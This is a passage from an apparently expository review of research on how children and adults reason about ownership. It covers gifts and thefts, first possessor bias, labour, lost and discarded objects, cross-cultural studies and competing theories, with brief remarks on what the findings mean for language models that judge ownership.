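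The clay in the Bristol experiment was also on loan, but the preschoolers still gave it to the makers. The two experiments differed in the participants' ages, and in Bristol both sides had lent their animals for reshaping, so nobody had exceeded the terms of the loan. Still, agreeing to let someone reshape an animal is not agreeing to give it away, and the adults who returned the clay to its owner may have had that in mind. Neither experiment made the comparison needed here, which is to vary permission to alter the object separately from permission to borrow it.

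### Starting and finishing

When two people work on an object, the labour rule should favour the one who did more. Blazsek, Heintz and Kominsky (2025), in *Who owns new creations?*, tested this with about 700 adults. In one story, Mike starts building a shelf, then goes on holiday. While he is away, his sister Laura finishes it with her own wood, and when he returns they argue about who keeps it.

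Participants favoured Mike in every experiment. When he had too little wood to finish the shelf alone, 58 of 74 chose him, and when he almost certainly had enough, 68 of 76 did. When Laura finished it as a shelf, 63 of 75 chose Mike. When she turned it into a coffee table, which he had never meant to build, 49 of 72 still said he should have it. Blazsek and colleagues treat this difference as not significant, but its p-value of 0.023 is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so Laura's change of plan probably helped her a little. In the last experiment, Mike had built 10%, 50% or 90% of the shelf before he left. The proportion affected how strongly people favoured him, but they favoured him even at 10%.

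Blazsek and colleagues think that people ask whose contribution was more necessary, much as Friedman proposed for the hunter and the fox. When Mike had done a tenth of the work, participants rated the likelihood that the shelf would be finished at about 75 out of 100 without Laura and 40 without Mike, which fits the necessity account well. Blazsek and colleagues also raise a simpler explanation, that Laura took over somebody else's project and was in effect stealing it. Nobody in the story asks her to finish the shelf, so a version in which Mike invites her to do so would separate the two explanations. If her claim improved sharply, that would show that consent matters here as well.

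### A birthday present and a stolen bus

Making something leaves visible evidence in the object, but a toy horse looks the same after it has been given away or stolen as it did before. In *Children's understanding of ownership transfers*, Blake and Harris (2009) acted out two stories with dolls for 179 children aged two to five to see whether they could tell a gift from a theft.

In the gift story, Jill looks around her bedroom, finds a toy horse, wraps it up and gives it to Sarah at Sarah's birthday party in the park. In the theft story, Billy brings a toy bus from his bedroom to the park and leaves it while he gets a drink of water. John takes the bus, and Billy cannot find it when he comes back. The toys come from the characters' bedrooms because, in a pilot study set in a school, some children had assumed that the toy belonged to the school.

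After checking that the child remembered whose toy it was at the start, the experimenter asked three questions about each story. Did the toy still belong to the first character, or did it now belong to the second? Who could take it home? Did the second character need to give it back? The last two questions were meant to rule out sharing, because children in the pilot had let the second character play with the toy in both stories.

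A child with a first possessor bias would always be right about who owns the toy after the theft and always wrong after the gift. Jill and Billy each had their toy first and owned it when the story began. John's theft changes who has the bus but not who owns it, so the first possessor is still the owner. Jill's gift changes the owner, so naming the first possessor is a mistake. The bias leads to mistakes only when ownership has changed, so the child would also be right about loans and losses.

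A two-year-old who says that the stolen bus is Billy's has not shown any understanding of theft, because a child who always names the first possessor would give the same answer. Children of all four ages did well on the theft story, and they did not improve between two and five. On the gift story, two-year-olds did worse than chance, three-year-olds were at chance and older children were above it. Blake and Harris therefore called a child competent only if they answered at least five of the six questions correctly, which nobody can do by always naming the first character or always naming the second. They counted a child as biased if the child favoured the first possessor in at least five answers.

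| Age | Competent (child characters) | First possessor bias (child characters) | Competent (adult characters) | First possessor bias (adult characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 19% | 50% | 31% | 44% |
| 3 | 37% | 29% | 29% | 39% |
| 4 | 42% | 15% | 26% | 19% |
| 5 | 73% | 8% | 64% | 8% |

A child who guessed at random would have about an 11% chance of reaching either cut-off, but small children do not guess at random. When asked whether the toy had to go back, 88% of the two-year-olds and 58% of the three-year-olds said yes in both stories. Saying yes, like naming the first possessor, is right for the theft and wrong for the gift, so a child who tends to say yes can appear to have the bias. A child who said yes twice and guessed at the other four questions would reach the cut-off for the bias 31% of the time. Among the two-year-olds, 50% reached it, which is still well above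 that rate. For the three-year-olds, a similar calculation gives roughly 20% against an observed 29%, a small difference in a group of 52. When Blake and Harris reanalysed the results without the yes-or-no question, three-year-olds were above chance even on the gift.

Their second experiment, with 96 other children, removed the problem by asking whether the second character could keep the object or had to give it back. Three-year-olds were again at chance on the gift story, and 39% showed the bias. The bias is therefore probably real at three, though that group had only 28 children.

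Blake and Harris had wondered whether young children rejected Jill's gift because they thought that children aren't allowed to give their toys away, so the characters in this experiment were adults. Mrs Blue gives Mrs Yellow a lamp, and Mr Green takes Mr Brown's blanket. Young children did no better with adult givers, but the change had an unexpected effect on four-year-olds. A third of them consistently favoured whoever ended up with the object, and so let Mr Green keep the stolen blanket. Blake and Harris suggest that children often see adults take things away from children and hardly ever see an adult punished for stealing. This is a reasonable guess, but it concerns only nine children, the child and adult stories also differed in other ways, and no group heard both.

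Most five-year-olds could also explain their answers. In the first experiment, 75% of them correctly answered the question about returning the toy in both stories and gave a suitable reason, such as that it was a birthday present or that John had taken the bus. Only 30% of four-year-olds and 13% of three-year-olds did so.

### Why a gift is harder to follow than a theft

In the theft story, a child only has to keep remembering that the bus is Billy's while John carries it away. After the gift, the child has to replace one owner with another, though nothing about the horse has changed. Blake and Harris compare this with an experiment on a stuffed frog called Lucy. Toddlers met Lucy, and later, in another room, an experimenter told them she had spilled water on the frog. Asked to fetch Lucy, 22-month-olds chose the wet frog. 19-month-olds did not, although they succeeded in a simpler version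 where they heard the news with the toys in front of them. A child who goes to look for Lucy can see that she is wet, but nobody can see that a toy has a new owner, so the old owner may be harder to replace.

Blake and Harris also point out that parents settle quarrels over toys inconsistently, which may make toddlers distrust spoken claims as well. A child who cannot predict how a parent will decide might reasonably assume that ownership never transfers permanently.

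The explanations differ on whether three-year-olds have an understanding of gifts that the bias masks. Blake and Harris propose testing this with a giver who has far more stickers than she needs and hands over one or two. If the bias is masking an understanding, it should weaken when the giver loses so little, and three-year-olds should then accept that the stickers have a new owner. One finding suggests that three-year-olds don't have much understanding to mask. Nancekivell, in *Preschoolers' reasoning about the "how", "what" and "when" of ownership*, asked 70 children aged three to five why a character owned, liked or used certain objects. Four- and five-year-olds, but not three-year-olds, explained ownership by past events such as buying, giving and finding.

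### Lost toys and toys left by the bin

Gifts and thefts involve a second person, but an owner can lose or discard something alone. The Shanghai experiments in *Who Is the Rightful Owner?* added a story about each. A child either forgets a toy on a bus or throws one away next to a rubbish bin, and another child picks it up. The finder does the same thing in both stories, but the original owner still owns the toy on the bus and has given up the toy by the bin, solely because of what the owner intended.

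The experimenter asked 94 children aged three to five, and 34 adults, the same three questions that Blake and Harris had used. Three-year-olds were above chance only on the theft story, four-year-olds were also above chance on the gift story, and five-year-olds were above chance on all four stories. The story about the discarded toy was the hardest for three-year-olds. They averaged 1.0 correct answer out of 3, below the 1.5 expected from guessing, because they assigned the toy to the child who had thrown it away.

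The participants' explanations suggest that the three-year-olds mostly didn't consider the original owner's state of mind. For the discarded toy, 23 of the 34 adults referred to it, typically saying that he didn't want the toy any more. So did 15 of 32 five-year-olds and 10 of 32 four-year-olds, but only 4 of 30 three-year-olds. The three-year-olds mostly said that the toy was originally his.

A simple bias toward the first possessor does not easily explain the children's answers about the lost toy. The first possessor is the right answer in that story, so three-year-olds should have done as well as they did on theft, but they performed at chance. Many of the children who chose the finder explained that he had found it. Finding a shell on a beach does make someone its owner, and some children seem to apply the same principle to a toy on a bus. Adults were also less sure about this story than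 about the others, averaging 2.4 out of 3, compared with a perfect score for the gift and the discarded toy. Li and Dong's students similarly could not decide between the owner of a lost cup and the finder who reworked it. Together, these results suggest that many people think losing something weakens the owner's claim, regardless of the law.

*Who Is the Rightful Owner?* also reports that many three-year-olds had a "loan bias", a tendency to think that anything that changes hands must eventually be returned. Blake and Harris had found almost no such bias in American children, and the paper connects the difference with Chinese upbringing, citing a children's song about handing a penny found in the street to a policeman. But the two studies used different criteria. Blake and Harris required a child to say both that the second character could take the toy home and that he had to return it.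 In Shanghai, a child only had to answer yes every time the experimenter asked whether the toy had to go back. By a similar standard, more than half of the American three-year-olds would have had a loan bias. Both results may therefore reflect young children's tendency to answer yes, with no cultural difference.

### Older children, without the birthday party

Five-year-olds who pass the gift story may be relying on what they know about birthdays. They can learn that the birthday child keeps the presents without understanding that owners can transfer what they own. Blake and Harris cite an older study in which most five-year-olds denied that children could take home things a shopkeeper had given them, or even things they had earned as payment, although 65% accepted that they could take home what they had bought.

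For *Exploring the first possessor bias in children*, Noles and Keil removed every mention of parties and presents and tested seven- to ten-year-olds and adults, with 20 people in each age group. Participants heard about two adults and an object, then said who owned the object at the end. In a second experiment, with 18 to 20 new people per group, the experimenter put a small unfamiliar object on the table and told the participant something like "I let you borrow this for the weekend". The table gives the percentage who named the first possessor, or the range of percentages where the first experiment included several versions of an event.

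| What happened to the object | Ages 7–8, other people | Ages 9–10, other people | Adults, other people | Ages 7–8, self | Ages 9–10, self | Adults, self |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lent | 95 | 80 | 100 | 83 | 95 | 100 |
| Given | 65 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sold | 45 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Handed over, then wanted back | 60–70 | 5–15 | 0–15 | 67 | 20 | 15 |
| Lost and found | 90–95 | 75 | 75–85 | 78 | 75 | 45 |
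| Stolen | 95 | 90 | 95 | 56 | 65 | 65 |
| Discarded | 75 | 35 | 5 | 50 | 20 | 10 |

Thirteen of the 20 seven- and eight-year-olds said that a gift still belonged to the giver, and nine said that a sold object still belonged to the seller. Almost none of the nine- and ten-year-olds gave either answer. The groups are small, but the drop from 65% to 5% for gifts is too large to be due to chance. Unless these children were unusual, the birthday context in the earlier studies helped the five-year-olds answer correctly.

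Noles and Keil offer two reasons why the mistake about gifts and sales disappeared when children received the object themselves. In most of the transfers children have experienced, an adult gave them something, and people tend to resolve doubtful cases in their own favour.

The theft results give some support to the second reason. Nearly everyone said that an object stolen by someone else still belonged to the victim, but when the participants were the thieves, about a third of the adults and almost half of the younger children said that it was now theirs. Adults were also much more willing to keep an object when they were the ones who had found it. A child who says "mine" after a gift may therefore understand gifts, or may just be inclined to say "mine". The loan results are evidence against greed alone, since 83% of the younger children said that an object the experimenter had lent them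 was still the experimenter's. Understanding and greed probably both affect children's answers, with greed making a difference mainly when a child is unsure.

Things the giver wanted back and things that had been thrown away still confused the younger children in the second experiment. The owner's wishes are harder to read in both cases, because the giver has changed her mind since handing the thing over, and someone who throws a pen away has not chosen anybody to have it.

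### The order in which the abilities appear

These experiments tested different children on different tasks, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the order in which the abilities develop. In *Preliminary Evidence for Progressions in Ownership Reasoning over the Preschool Period* (2023), Nancekivell, Davidson and colleagues gave four established tasks to the same 72 children in Michigan, 40 of them aged two and a half to three and 32 aged four and a half to five. The easiest task was identifying the owners of familiar objects, followed by working out who owns an object from who controls permission to use it, understanding transfers, and keeping track of ownership within sets of identical objects.

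Nancekivell and colleagues used a Guttman test to look for the order. In a perfect Guttman sequence, a child who passes a harder task also passes every easier one, so a child who understands transfers should never fail on permission. Four tasks allow 16 combinations of passes and failures, and only five of these fit any given order. The order they found explained 81.9% of the children's performance. This is probably the share of children whose results fitted the order exactly, since 59 of 72 children is 81.9%.

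This support is weaker than it sounds. A two-year-old who fails all four tasks and a four-year-old who passes them all fit any order, so neither is evidence that permission comes before transfers. The sample had no three-year-olds, so it may have included many such children. The sequence does agree with the separate experiments, in which children used refusals of permission from about three and a half and mostly mastered the gift story later.

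Nancekivell and colleagues regard the two earliest abilities as foundations for the others. On their account, a child first learns to include a familiar owner in the mental record of an object, then recognises that control is central to ownership. The order in which the abilities appear is compatible with this account but does not establish it, since children may pass a task later only because it is harder to do. Keeping track of several identical objects requires a lot of memory, so a child might fail at it even if she understands that one of them is hers.

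## How children treat other people's things

A child who says that a ball is Sally's may still grab it. To find out whether children hold back, psychologists have recorded who takes what from whom during play. They have also run experiments in which a child could easily take somebody else's belongings.

### Disputes over toys

Most conflicts between children aged two to five are about property, according to the observational studies that Blake and Harris review. Six-month-olds don't fight over toys, though if two of them touch the same toy, the one who had it first tends to keep it. By nine months, babies protest when another baby takes something from them or is about to. Among children aged 18 months to seven years, the child who has the toy when a dispute starts usually wins. Blake and colleagues say that three- and four-year-olds who try to take toys from other children seldom succeed.

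A child holding a toy would win many disputes over it just by having a grip on it, even if nobody recognised a right to it. Bakeman and Brownlee (1982), whose results Blake and Harris summarise, compared how children who had taken a toy responded when challenged for it by the child who had it first or by a different child. In a group aged about 44 months, takers resisted the earlier holder less. Takers aged 18 months made no such distinction. The taker had the toy in both situations, so grip cannot explain why the older children gave way more readily to the earlier holder.

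Blake and Harris conclude that by the age of four, children recognise that the first possessor of a toy keeps some rights over it even after a while without it. This is a reasonable reading, but observers cannot control who challenges whom. A child who has just lost a toy probably wants it more than a newcomer does and may pull harder or cry, and the older takers may have been responding to that. Nursery toys also usually belong to the nursery, so the 44-month-olds may have been respecting another child's turn rather than ownership.

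Ownership does seem to matter in disputes over a toy that belongs to one of the children. Kanngiesser, Rossano and colleagues (2019), in *Children, but not great apes, respect ownership*, cite several studies in which toddlers claimed their own toys and won fights over them, regardless of who was holding them. But owners may fight harder because they are fond of their toys. A record of disputes also leaves out every occasion when a child saw another child's toy and didn't touch it. Observing real disputes can show who tends to win, but to find out why, researchers have to assign ownership themselves and vary it.

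### Protesting on someone else's behalf

In *Young children's understanding of violations of property rights*, Rossano, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) had an actor take an object for himself and then try to throw it away in front of two- and three-year-olds. The object belonged to the actor, the child or a third party. Some children might object to anything being thrown away, even the actor's own things, so the important question was whether children protested more when the object didn't belong to the actor.

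Two- and three-year-olds both often protested about their own objects, but only the three-year-olds protested more about a third party's object than about the actor's. A two-year-old who objects to losing a toy may just want the toy, whereas a three-year-old gains nothing by defending someone else's. Protest on behalf of a third party is therefore much better evidence that the child thinks people in general should not take what isn't theirs.

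Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2013) found that three-year-olds also protest when someone interferes with an owner's right to let another person use a thing. If they understood only that non-owners must keep off other people's things, they would have no reason to defend Ben's use of the bicycle that Ana lent him. PsyPost's *Young children are just as likely to respond to the needs of* (2015) describes experiments in which children as young as three preferred to return lost items to their owners and, if they couldn't, still prevented a third party from taking them.

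Children are just as firm when they judge disputes in stories. Friedman's team told 40 four- and five-year-olds about a boy who is using a crayon and a girl who owns it and wants it back. About 75% of the children sided with the girl, according to Science News' *Kids own up to ownership*. In *Young Children Give Priority to Ownership When Judging Who Should Use an Object*, Neary and Friedman (2014) presented similar disputes to 269 children and 154 adults. Children aged three to seven sided with the owner, and did so more than the adults did. From age four, they set the owner's rights aside when someone would otherwise be harmed. So when preschoolers grab another child's toy, it is probably not because they think owners' rights are unimportant.

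Infants may not yet have this concern for owners in their first year or so. In *Do Infants Prefer Owners over Thieves?*, Fonn, Zahl and Thomsen (2025) showed puppet plays to 66 infants aged 10 to 13 months. One puppet repeatedly appeared with a box, and then another puppet tried to pull the box away while a voice cried "No!" An experimenter then held out both puppets and noted which one the infant touched first. The owner was the choice of 17 of the 34 infants who saw the taker win the struggle, and 15 of the 32 who saw the owner keep the box.

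Fonn and colleagues calculated that these results were four to five times as probable if infants have no preference as if they have one. This is moderate evidence against a preference, but with 66 infants, a mild one, such as 60% choosing the owner, remains possible. The infants may also not have understood that the box belonged to anyone. The method itself is in some doubt because a recent replication with more than 500 infants did not reproduce its best-known result, that infants reach for a puppet that helps another rather than one that hinders it.

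### Four gummy bears and two children

Protest is a response to what somebody else does. To test whether children hold back from taking other people's things, Kanngiesser and colleagues built an apparatus that let four-year-olds take each other's sweets. Two children of the same sex, from the same kindergarten group, stood on opposite sides of it. Each used a stick to push two small containers of gummy bears along transparent tubes until they dropped onto sliding trays in the middle. Green dots marked one child's containers and blue dots the other's. Either child could then pull any of the four trays to their own side.

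In half of the sessions, both children could reach the trays at once. In the other half, a stop sign kept one child away for 45 seconds, which gave the other child plenty of time to take everything. The experimenter turned her back while the children pulled the trays, and she never used words like "yours" about the sweets.

Kanngiesser and colleagues had already run nearly the same test on pairs of chimpanzees and bonobos, using food pellets wrapped in red or blue paper. The table shows the average share of the retrieved items that went to the individual who had worked for them, and how often the individual with first access took all four.

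| | Own items, both with access at once | Own items, one delayed | First to have access took everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bonobos | 42% | 49% | 85% of trials |
| Chimpanzees | 54% | 50% | 95% of trials |
| Four-year-olds | 93% | 94% | 4% of trials |

The apes took food regardless of who had worked for it, so their results show what happens in the task without restraint. The children rarely used the delay to take their partner's containers. They took one or two in 32 of 224 trials, and in 18 of those they handed containers back.

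The children nearly always picked containers of their own colour, which a wish to share equally would not explain by itself. Each child had worked for two containers, so a child who cared only about equal numbers could have taken any two. About 60% of the children's relevant remarks while collecting the sweets were claims of ownership, such as "This one belongs to me", and almost none mentioned fairness. They may still have treated the colours as a rule of the game, with blue for one side and green for the other. Kanngiesser and colleagues suggest letting one child work for three containers and the other for one, which would separate ownership from equal shares. To rule out a colour game, an experimenter would also have to remove the dots.

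The child who had to wait stood on the other side of the apparatus, and children occasionally called out things like "Don't take mine!" The apes were in separate rooms and could not object in words. The experiment therefore shows that four-year-olds in one German city leave a partner's sweets alone when the partner can't reach them but can see and complain.

### When the other child is away

Owning something is of little benefit if the owner has to stand guard over it, so testing how children behave when the owner is absent is more demanding. It is also closer to the situation of an AI agent handling a colleague's files. In *Children's respect for ownership across diverse societies*, Kanngiesser, Rossano and colleagues (2019) gave a similar task to 152 children aged five to seven in four societies, again assigning each child to one side and marking the items with colours.

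Most children took their own things and left the partner's when the partner was present. Kanngiesser and colleagues found that some children in every society still did so when the partner was absent, but how strongly children respected the partner's things then varied considerably between societies. Confusion about ownership probably does not explain much of the taking in the partner's absence, since most children got it right in front of their partner, so some must have knowingly taken what belonged to the other child.

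Fonn and colleagues cite three findings to support the view that respect for ownership is a convention children learn: the variation between societies, the apes' behaviour, and the late age at which children begin to protest on behalf of others. The variation is weaker support than it may seem, because children everywhere could accept the same rule but differ in how readily they break it when no one is looking, or in whom they regard as the owner.

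An absent partner cannot protest or take revenge on the spot, and is not there as a reminder that the sweets belong to someone. Any of these differences could matter, and comparing presence with absence does not separate them. An experimenter could separate them by, for example, having the partner watch through a window without being able to speak.

### Why knowing the owner is not enough

Three-year-olds defend other people's property against third parties, but children still fight over toys well into primary school. In *A developmental perspective on the minimalist model*, Blake (2023) argues that children enforce property rights on behalf of others before they respect those rights themselves, and considers three explanations.

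One possible explanation for why children take other people's things is that they take only from those they don't regard as partners in cooperation. Blake thinks this unlikely, because toddlers observed over time both took things from and gave things to the same children. A second is that other people's claims seem weaker to children than their own. When Davoodi, Nelson and Blake told children aged four to seven that they could take another child's objects, they took more of the objects that the other child had found than of those the other child had made. So the strength of an owner's claim affects what children do as well as what they say. But the study compared two kinds of claim that another child had, so it does not by itself show that children see other people's claims as weaker than their own.

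Blake's third explanation is that children generally recognise moral rules before they follow them. Three-year-olds say they should give another child half of their stickers, but keep more for themselves when they have the chance. Growing self-control may help close this gap. The psychologist Madison Pesowski takes a similar view of toddlers in an interview with Fraser Valley Current. She points out that two-year-olds expect owners to be upset when someone takes their property without permission, so a toddler who fights over a toy may understand ownership but have trouble acting on that understanding.

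The gap may be smaller than Blake suggests, because the evidence for it compares different children in different situations. The three-year-olds who protested were defending an object with a definite owner. Children in a nursery are often fighting over a toy that belongs to neither of them, and the one who grabs it may sincerely believe it is their turn. They also lose more by holding back. A child who gives up the only toy truck has no truck, whereas the German four-year-olds could leave their partner's gummy bears alone and still have two containers of their own. A direct test would ask children whose an object is and then give the same children a chance to take it, once when they have something similar of their own and once when they don't.

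It is even less clear how much adults contribute. *Who Is the Rightful Owner?* suggests that children learn about gifts and thefts early because parents praise giving and punish stealing, but that parents may rarely step in when a child picks up something lost. Friedman told Science News that he thinks a notion of property may instead grow out of young children's ideas about their own bodies, which other people may not touch without a reason. In his view, adults then teach children when to disregard ownership, for instance by lending a toy. Children's stricter verdicts in the crayon disputes fit Friedman's suggestion, but they concern what other people should do, so parents could still be the main reason that a child who knows the rule comes to obey it.

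Kanngiesser and colleagues describe ownership as a cooperative arrangement in which people refrain from taking each other's things on condition that others do the same. Their four-year-olds' behavior fits this account, but children who were only being prudent would have behaved the same way. The stop sign changed sides after every trial, so a child who took all four containers would be the one waiting behind it next time, and the partner would have a reason to retaliate. The apes faced the same prospect and took the food anyway, which suggests that the prospect of retaliation deters only those who can anticipate it or build an agreement on it. Giving one child first access on every trial would remove much of the reason for prudence. If that child still left the partner's gummy bears alone, the child could not be acting out of fear of losing their own on the next turn.

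## Agreement across cultures and among adults, and the theories that explain it

Kanngiesser and colleagues found that children in some societies left an absent partner's things alone much more reliably than children in others. If judgements about who owns a thing vary as much, a language model that matches one group's judgements will differ from another's. People widely agree that property should be respected. Fonn and colleagues cite a review of records from 60 small-scale societies, most of which included descriptions of such respect, nearly all of them approving. But people who agree that stealing is wrong can still disagree about who owns a particular thing.

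### Two dolls and a toy in seven places

In *Ownership reasoning in children across cultures*, Rochat, Robbins and colleagues (2014) told the same five stories to 176 children aged three or five in seven settings. Two settings were in Atlanta, one middle-class and one poor. Three were in Brazil, in a private daycare in Rio de Janeiro, a slum, and the streets of Recife, where children were living without adult supervision. The other two were a university daycare in Shanghai and a village of about a thousand people in Vanuatu, in the South Pacific.

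In each story, two identical dolls go for a walk, come across a toy and fight over it, both shouting "This is mine!" The experimenter put the toy midway between them and asked whose it was, who should have it, and whether the child could give it to a doll. The stories differed only in the background to the quarrel. The table gives the share of all the children who named a particular doll as the owner.

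| Background to the quarrel | Doll in question | Named as owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One doll had spent all day building the toy | The builder | 84% |
| One doll lived near the toy and saw it every morning | The one living near it | 76% |
| One doll had many toys and the other had none | The one with none | 66% |
| None | The one on the child's left | 53% |
| One doll saw the toy first, and the other grabbed it first | The one who grabbed it | 48% |

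Rochat and colleagues had expected first contact to be the most universal ground for ownership, because something like it appears even among hermit crabs, but the children's answers were at chance. Li and colleagues suggested that this was because a toy under a tree looks lost. A simpler explanation is that each doll was first in one way. In the script, one doll spots the toy from far off and calls out, and the other, who is nearer, grabs it. Children who firmly believe in first possession could still disagree about which way of being first counts.

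Building the toy was the clearest basis for ownership. In every setting, 79% to 100% of five-year-olds named the builder as the owner, although the groups had only 9 to 17 children each and the results from Vanuatu and the two poorer Brazilian settings fell just short of significance. The agreement across cultures is mainly among five-year-olds, because three-year-olds were mostly at chance except in middle-class Atlanta and Shanghai, where about 85% chose the builder.

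The agreement may not be about labour alone, either. Whoever builds a toy also handles it first and knows it best, as Rochat and colleagues acknowledge. The experimenter also asked "Who built the toy? Who did not?" just before asking whose it was, which children could have taken as a hint. The story about the doll who lived near the toy was meant to test familiarity, but a child could have reasoned that a toy close to somebody's house probably belongs to that person.

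Rochat and colleagues also conclude that children were especially decisive about the builder. They measured decisiveness by giving a child points for choosing the builder again on the second and third questions. A child who chose the other doll all three times scored zero despite being perfectly decisive, so the measure largely repeats the finding that children favoured the builder.

The settings differed more over wealth. About 86% of the five-year-olds in middle-class Atlanta and in Shanghai said that the toy belonged to the doll who had none, while no other group clearly favoured either doll. The settings also differed when the experimenter repeated each story with a toy that came apart into two equal halves. In Shanghai, 42% of the children split the toy between the dolls at least once. Children in the Vanuatu village and on the streets of Recife hardly ever did, although Rochat and colleagues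 had expected the villagers to be the most egalitarian. The researchers suspect that the village children did not dare to take apart something an adult had given them. If so, children can leave a toy whole out of good manners rather than because of a view about ownership.

### First possession in Papua and Kenya

Dani children, from an indigenous society in Papua, use several of the cues that Western children use to infer ownership. In *Ownership-attributing intuitions are cross-culturally shared*, Białek, Stefanczyk and colleagues (2024) tested 79 Dani children with an average age of seven. The children inferred ownership from who controlled permission, whose territory an object was on, and whether it was man-made or natural. Unlike three-year-olds in Western studies, they did not infer it from who was first seen with the object.

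But when one person started pursuing a goal and another achieved it, Dani children assigned ownership to the one who succeeded, so they would presumably have given the fox to Pierson. They therefore treated first possession as a way of acquiring something, but not as a sign that someone already owned it.

*Late emergence of the first possession heuristic* reports an experiment in which 112 Kikuyu children in Kenya, aged five to nine, watched videos of two women passing an object. Older children favoured the first possessor more often, but the eight- and nine-year-olds only did about as well as German five-year-olds. A separate check with 20 Kikuyu five-year-olds confirmed that they understood the videos, so confusion does not explain the delay.

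In communities where people often use each other's things, the first person seen with an object may be a poor guide to its owner. Children there would then be right to give first possession little weight, as the object-history account predicts. If this guess is correct, children in different places reason alike but reach different answers because they have learned different facts about how objects pass between people. Whether or not it is correct, a model that always names the first possessor answers like a German five-year-old and not like a Kikuyu child of the same age.

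### Adults who disagree without knowing it

Adults within a single culture can also disagree about ownership. In *People Have Systematically Different Ownership Intuitions in Seemingly Simple Cases*, Zhang, Bloom and Jara-Ettinger (2024) presented 120 American adults with simple events in which ownership of an object might pass from one character to another, and systematically varied the details. The adults gave similar answers about some events and sharply opposed answers about others. *People Have Systematically Different Intuitions about Ownership even in Seemingly Simple Cases* (Zhang, Bloom and Jara-Ettinger, 2022) summarises work in which participants rated how much each of the two characters owned the object, so they did not have to choose a single owner.

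Zhang and colleagues looked at each person's answers across the events and found signs of at least two intuitive theories of ownership. Some people base ownership mainly on what the characters intend, while others give priority to physical possession.

Blazsek and Heintz's example of a newspaper on a train illustrates how the two theories differ. While a passenger is reading his newspaper, it is his under both theories, because he is holding it and means to keep it. He then gets up and leaves it on the seat with his other belongings, intending to come back. This weakens his claim under the possession theory but not under the intention theory. If Hans then picks the newspaper up, it becomes his under the possession theory, but under the intention theory it still belongs to the passenger, who never meant to give it up. If the passenger had instead got off the train and deliberately left the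 newspaper behind, Hans would be the owner under both theories.

People's answers only partly fit this account. The 38% of Blazsek and Heintz's participants who named the taker even when the other person seemed to want the item back could be the people who prioritise possession. But if everyone held one of the two theories, all participants should have named the taker when the other person had finished with the item, and only 70% did. The ambiguous story about the book in the shop may partly explain the shortfall, and some people may hold neither theory.

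In a study of 130 adults, Zhang and colleagues found that people's views on who owned an object predicted whether they thought it acceptable for someone to use, alter, control or destroy it. The same was true for another 130 adults when the questions did not mention ownership. So people who call the newspaper Hans's will probably also think that he can fill in the crossword or throw it away. This suggests that the disagreement is not only about the word "own", which some people may use to mean "have". If it were, the two camps should agree about what Hans may do with the newspaper.

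In another experiment, 120 adults were unaware of these conflicts and overestimated how much others would agree. This is a problem for anyone collecting "correct" answers about ownership. If a developer asks one person to label each case, the label reflects that person's theory, and the person has little reason to mention that others might disagree.

Averaging many people's answers can hide how much they disagree. Suppose 100 people each divide 100 points between the passenger and Hans to show who owns the newspaper. If 60 people give all their points to the passenger and 40 give all theirs to Hans, the average is 60 to 40. A model that also answers 60 to 40 matches the average, although none of the 100 people gave that answer. For answers like those that Xiao and colleagues collected, the spread therefore matters as well as the average.

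There is therefore no single human pattern for a model to match. Across the cultures tested so far, older children largely agree about makers, permission and territory, but agree less about first possession. Adults in the same country can also disagree when intention and possession conflict.

### A theory about owners

Nancekivell, Friedman and Gelman proposed in 2019 that people have a naive theory of ownership. A naive theory is an untaught framework that children form early, revise with experience, and use to explain and predict what happens in one area of life. In Smith-Flores and colleagues' summary of the proposal, people understand that ownership creates an unobservable connection between a person and a thing, and they use this to predict how people will feel and act. A child who learns that a ball is Sally's can work out that Billy should ask before using it and that Sally will be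 upset if it disappears.

On this account, the theory of ownership is separate from people's understanding of minds. Children know, for example, that someone can own a thing without liking it. The account also implies that the parts of the theory should be connected, which fits the finding by Nancekivell, Vanstone and Nishikiori that judgements about owning data and controlling it emerge at about the same age.

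Boyer (2022), in *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation*, objects that a naive theory of ownership requires prior assumptions about possession and ownership, which also need explaining. If children recognise owners because they have a theory that already includes the idea of an owner, we still do not know where that idea came from. This is a serious problem if the theory is meant to explain where the idea of ownership comes from, but much less of one if it only describes how people organise what they know about ownership.

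Smith-Flores and colleagues question whether the theory is really separate from understanding minds. They start from a model of how people explain each other's actions:

*U(p, o) = R(o) − C(p)*

Here *p* is a plan, *o* is its intended outcome, *R* is the reward of the outcome, *C* is the cost of the plan, and *U* is the reward minus the cost. Somebody who walks past the nearest café to reach a distant one must expect a greater reward there, since the longer walk has a higher cost. Smith-Flores and colleagues suggest that children understand ownership as an exclusive link between a person and the rewards of a thing, so that any loss or damage is a cost to that person.

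To test this, they asked 72 children aged three to eight to rate what characters did with other people's things, from 1 for very good to 4 for very bad. The average rating was 2.2 for looking at or thinking about something, 3.2 for touching or drawing on it, and 3.6 for taking it home or eating it. An earlier study they cite found that children accept someone repairing another person's broken property without asking, which makes sense if children consider the owner's gains and losses.

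However, as Smith-Flores and colleagues concede, stealing a teddy bear can be worse than touching it under other theories too. A child also has to know whose cookie it was before working out who is worse off when somebody eats it. The proposal may explain how children judge violations of ownership, but not how they identify the owner.

### Competition, cooperation and the self

In Boyer's own model, intuitions like "this is hers" come from two systems that also serve other purposes, rather than from a special theory of ownership. One handles competition for resources, which many species engage in. The other handles cooperation that benefits everyone involved, such as sharing and trade.

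Boyer's example of a place in a queue shows why the model is attractive. Anyone who pushes in will probably meet resistance, and everyone waits more peacefully if people keep to their places. Together, these facts could lead people to feel that a place belongs to the person waiting in it, even though no one has property rights in it. Boyer also applies the model to bus seats, squatters and disputes over indigenous land.

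He contrasts it with the view that ownership intuitions are simply social norms that children learn from their culture, a view he considers ad hoc. His reply to commentators, *Ownership psychology, its antecedents and consequences* (Boyer, 2023), describes property norms as partly a product of ownership psychology, so the two explanations can be compatible.

Friedman's objection to Boyer's model seems the strongest. *Ownership and Willingness to Compete for Resources* (Friedman, 2023) argues that the model may predict the wrong intuitions and may require too much thinking, because people would have to track cues to how motivated others are to compete for things. The buried gold in Goulding and Friedman's experiment is a difficult case for the model. Ben could not have been motivated to compete for a nugget he had never heard of, but children mostly said it was his. Boyer could answer that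 Ben would want the nugget as soon as he found out about it, but then children would have to predict the wishes of people who know nothing about the object.

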